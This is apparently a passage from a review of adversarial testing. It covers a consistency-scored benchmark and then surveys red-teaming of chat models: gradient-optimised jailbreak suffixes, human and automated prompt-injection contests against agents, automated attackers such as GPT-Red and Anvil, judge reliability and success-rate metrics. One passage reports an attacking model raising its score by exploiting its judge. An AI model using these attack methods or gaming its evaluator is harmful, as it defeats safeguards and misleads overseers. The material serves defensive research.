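
*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, combines human-written adversarial prompts with a stricter measure of success. Its prompts are meant to be easy for people, but each original prompt had been missed by at least one recent model. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variants. The variants set the same kind of task but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

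Each model answered every prompt six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in total. If a model answered a prompt correctly c times out of six, the probability that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

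C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score.

The consistency score is very strict. Suppose a model answers three of the prompts correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six. It is right on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but the family's consistency score is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

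| Model | Correct on a single try | Consistently correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five averaged 86% on consistency. This stricter measure also separates the models much more clearly, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. Refusals account for about 4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall on consistency. Requiring consistency can therefore also make a nearly saturated test useful again, without a search for harder questions.

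High single-try scores are unsurprising, because an original prompt was kept if there was even one error in 20 attempts by five models. This is a much weaker filter than keeping only the prompts that a single model gets wrong. Most of the 18 models tested, including all the strongest, also came out after the prompts were finished, so few of them had influenced which prompts were kept.

The remaining errors seem to reflect weaknesses that models share. In 122 of the families, at least two models made errors, and in 83 of these, a single prompt caused at least half of the family's failures. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts in the family caused very few errors. These results make it less convincing to object that an adversarial test only records the quirks of one model.

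Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 points on vision. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors by cause, although it was one of the models tested. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and attributed 72% to vision.

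Models also still use shortcuts. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle even though a key detail had been changed, or it accepted a false premise in the question.

People and models struggled with different tasks. Across all 315 candidate prompts, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). Models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. A test that people check can reveal this kind of difference, which a test of increasingly advanced knowledge would miss.

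People still get some of the "easy for people" prompts wrong. Working without calculators or other tools, individuals were 90.8% accurate on the original prompts that stayed in the test, and the best models did better than that on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same prompts repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the consistency scores. If a person's errors were independent, someone who was 90.8% accurate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster on particular prompts, as the models' errors do, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be well below 100%.

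## Does the same distinction hold for attacks on chat models?

Suppose a shop tells its chatbot never to offer a discount above 10%, and a customer asks for 30% off. The chatbot can turn the customer down in thousands of different sentences, all of them acceptable. There is no single correct label y to compare the reply with, so an attack succeeds if the reply breaks a stated rule:

V(x, f(x)) = 1

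Here x is the message, f(x) is the model's reply, and V is a judge that returns 1 if the reply breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

A simple program can check whether an attack broke a rule about an action, such as issuing a discount code. A person or another language model has to judge whether a reply gives real help with a crime. Tamber and colleagues point out that a chat model can produce an almost unlimited range of undesirable replies, which makes success hard to define. They instead studied models that score text, because an attack on those models succeeds if a bad answer outranks a good one.

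Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, often before release. OpenAI assigned more than 100 outside red teamers to GPT-4 before its launch, according to VentureBeat. Two common kinds of attack are the jailbreaks that AISI looks for and the prompt injections that GPT-Red writes, both described in the previous section.

### Optimised strings and written prompts

Some attacks on chat models closely resemble perturbation attacks. The attacker starts with a request that the model refuses and searches for a small addition that makes the model comply. The request itself stays the same, so the model should still refuse, just as an altered film review should keep its label. Zou and colleagues automated this search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends a short string of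 tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose them, as HotFlip uses gradients to choose character changes. The string is gibberish to a reader, much like the ten words that Jia and Liang's AddAny method added to paragraphs.

When an attack adds a string to a request, the request itself stays intact, so its meaning can't drift as it does when an attack swaps synonyms. The reply needs checking instead, because it may sound cooperative but contain nothing useful.

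The prompts and conversations that people write to attack chat models correspond to human-written adversarial examples. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from people who tried to get language models to give harmful replies. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but size made little difference for the other types of model tested.

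In the same year, Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which a language model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. The model wrote new questions rather than editing earlier ones, so a machine-made attack on a chat model is not necessarily a perturbation. Many recent automated attackers also write fluent text, so comparing human and machine attacks now largely means comparing text written by people with text written by machines.

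### People against automated attackers

In image research, algorithms that need little compute break defences far more reliably than any person could. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this did not carry over to language models, where expert human attackers routinely did better than slow, compute-intensive optimisers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, can take 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a 20-token string.

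Nasr and colleagues then compared people with a stronger automated attack, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes. More than 500 people entered their online competition, where they used prompt injection against AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages. The competition and the search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries.

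But hundreds of people could try each combination, while the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is clearer evidence that a large and varied group of attackers is valuable than that a person beats a machine.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles such as extracting a secret from a protected model. When users automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones 8. Successful manual attacks were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared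 with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones.

Users chose their own method, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. They automated the harder puzzles more often, which should have lowered the success rate for automation, but people who write software to attack a model are probably also more skilled and persistent, which would have raised it. Manual attacks also look fast because they include the easy puzzles, since few people automate a task that takes two minutes.

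Results from 2026 favour automation much more strongly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. People had succeeded on every combination in Nasr and colleagues' competition, so the two studies probably counted human success differently or used targets of very different difficulty.

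Anthropic built a similar system called Anvil, which runs on Claude. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 about the announcement, reports its results. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 pairings and matched them in the other. In a separate test, Anvil took 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts took about 102,200.

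Human testing can also be slow. 智东西 reports that testers in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks testing a classifier that blocks biological misuse. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

In the earlier comparisons on classifiers, people's clearest advantage seemed to be that they needed few queries. Anvil's result reverses this, at least on that one test. By late 2026, specialised automated attackers seem to be both faster and more successful than people when the goal is clear and the attacker can tell how close it is to succeeding.

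### Do people still find anything different?

An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one trick. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated attackers that either reused known strategies or tried new ones that didn't work.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measures this tendency. An attacking model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and a second model converted each attack into a vector. Variety was the average distance between the vectors for the same request. After 12 rounds of training with a reward for success alone, variety fell to 61–63% of its starting level in the three runs, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety initially rose in two of the runs, so a short experiment could have missed the decline. Both models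 were small, and larger attackers may behave differently.

People and algorithms also miss different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss unnatural but effective inputs that optimisers find, while automated methods have not produced some strategies that people invented. In tests of *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system that looks for new kinds of attack, one strategy that it devised succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 40% and 63% for two strategies that people had devised. Combining strategies generally worked better than using one alone.

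Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that many comparisons favour automation because they fix the list of harms in advance. An optimiser can search that list thoroughly but won't find harms outside it. Gaikwad thinks finding those harms takes people who know the places and languages in which others will use the model.

As evidence, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests produced an unsafe reply, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did (9.3%). This supports the claim that English tests miss failures, although a small language model judged the replies and no native speakers checked them. It doesn't support the claim that automation can't find such failures, because a program found these by translating an English list. Testing that claim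 would require both people and an automated attacker to look for harms that aren't on an existing list.

Companies still pay people to attack chat models. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, relaunched its platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

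Human verifiers checked the labels of human-written examples for classifiers. A contest with a million attempts has too many for people to check each one, so a program or language model usually makes the first decision.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when few attacks succeed. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks truly succeed. A judge that recognises all 100 but also wrongly accepts 2% of the 9,900 failures will report 298 successes, two-thirds of them false. For the same reason, wrong labels make up a larger share of a test built from a model's apparent errors.

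An automated attacker can make this problem worse by learning to exploit the judge's errors. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model had raised its score by repeating a string many times, which was little evidence that the target's defence was weak. They checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

Having people settle disputes corrects only some of the errors that automated judges make. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Gray Swan and AISI, 2025), automated judges decided first and human experts ruled on appeals. Contestants have little reason to appeal a decision in their favour, so appeals probably correct missed successes much more often than false ones.

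Recognising harm in unfamiliar areas takes specialist knowledge, which can make human judges difficult to use. For this reason, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automatic judges, although its researchers would have preferred human ones.

Checking actions is more dependable where the task allows it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a program in 39 of their 41 scenarios to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. In 32 of these, a language model also judged the agent's visible reply. Requiring an attack to pass both checks reduces false successes but also makes the attack harder, because it usually had to leave no sign in the reply. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with those of contests that require only the action.

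### What does a success rate count?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The success rate for these attacks depends on the unit counted. It was about 3.4% per attempt and averaged 12.7% per session, in which a person could make several attempts. Participants got every model to break every rule at least once, so the rate was 100% when counted by pairs of model and rule.

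The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others, but successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

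The difficulty of the task can matter more to an attack's success than any other factor. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a contest with 217 active players, in which about 98% solved the first challenge and 34% solved the last.

Success rates from open contests can even make a defense appear to help attackers. When Nasr and colleagues had people attack Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Adding a filter shouldn't make an attack easier. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or they had learned more by the time they tried the filtered one.

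For automated attacks, counting queries hides large differences in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. Running a model once takes approximately

2 × N × L operations

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 200 tokens, that is 2.8 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations for every part of an attack and report how many it takes, on average, to reach a 50% success rate.

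They compared three attacks: Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a language model that rewrites the request after each failure, and a set of ready-made templates. Each had up to ten steps. The table gives the computing cost in trillions of operations for one model, and success rates for that model and two versions of another:

| Attack | Cost of 50% success, Qwen2.5-7B | Success, Qwen2.5-7B | Success, Qwen3-4B | Success, Qwen3-4B with extra safety training |
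|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 399.7 | 73% | 36% | 67% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 38.9 | 97% | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 | 94% | 86% | 83% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, optimised strings took about 17 times as much computation as templates and succeeded less often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient ran for only ten steps, so the success rates probably understate what it could achieve with more. Measuring computation also leaves out the work of inventing the templates. It doesn't easily extend to human attackers either, who mainly spend time, so comparisons with people need to include hours and money as well.

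### Which lessons carry over from classifiers?

Training on a fixed collection of attacks works as poorly for chat models as it did for classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train a model on attacks prepared in advance. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had let through only 2% of a standard set of prompt injections, but an attack that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the other two always or nearly always succeeded. Nasr and colleagues note that in image research, only training that keeps generating new attacks, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, has given meaningful protection.

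Protection against one kind of attack may also not extend to another. Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with rewritten requests but easier to break with optimised strings (last two columns of the table). This result comes from a single pair of models, but it is similar to the result for the classifiers that resisted the attack they had trained on and remained vulnerable to TextFooler.

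The choice of target still affects how widely an attack works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. But Dziemian and colleagues found 95 attacks that succeeded against an open-weight Qwen model and failed against every closed model. Quizbowl writers had seen a similar asymmetry between their two target systems.

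Having more attacks does not make up for a lack of variety. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

The claim that human-written attacks make better training data has much weaker support for chat models. The comparisons above measure how often human and machine attacks succeed, not what a model learns from them. To test the claim, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on human attacks and another on the same number of machine attacks, then have new attackers try to break both. Even for question answering, a simpler task, the randomised experiments gave conflicting results about the value of adversarial training data.
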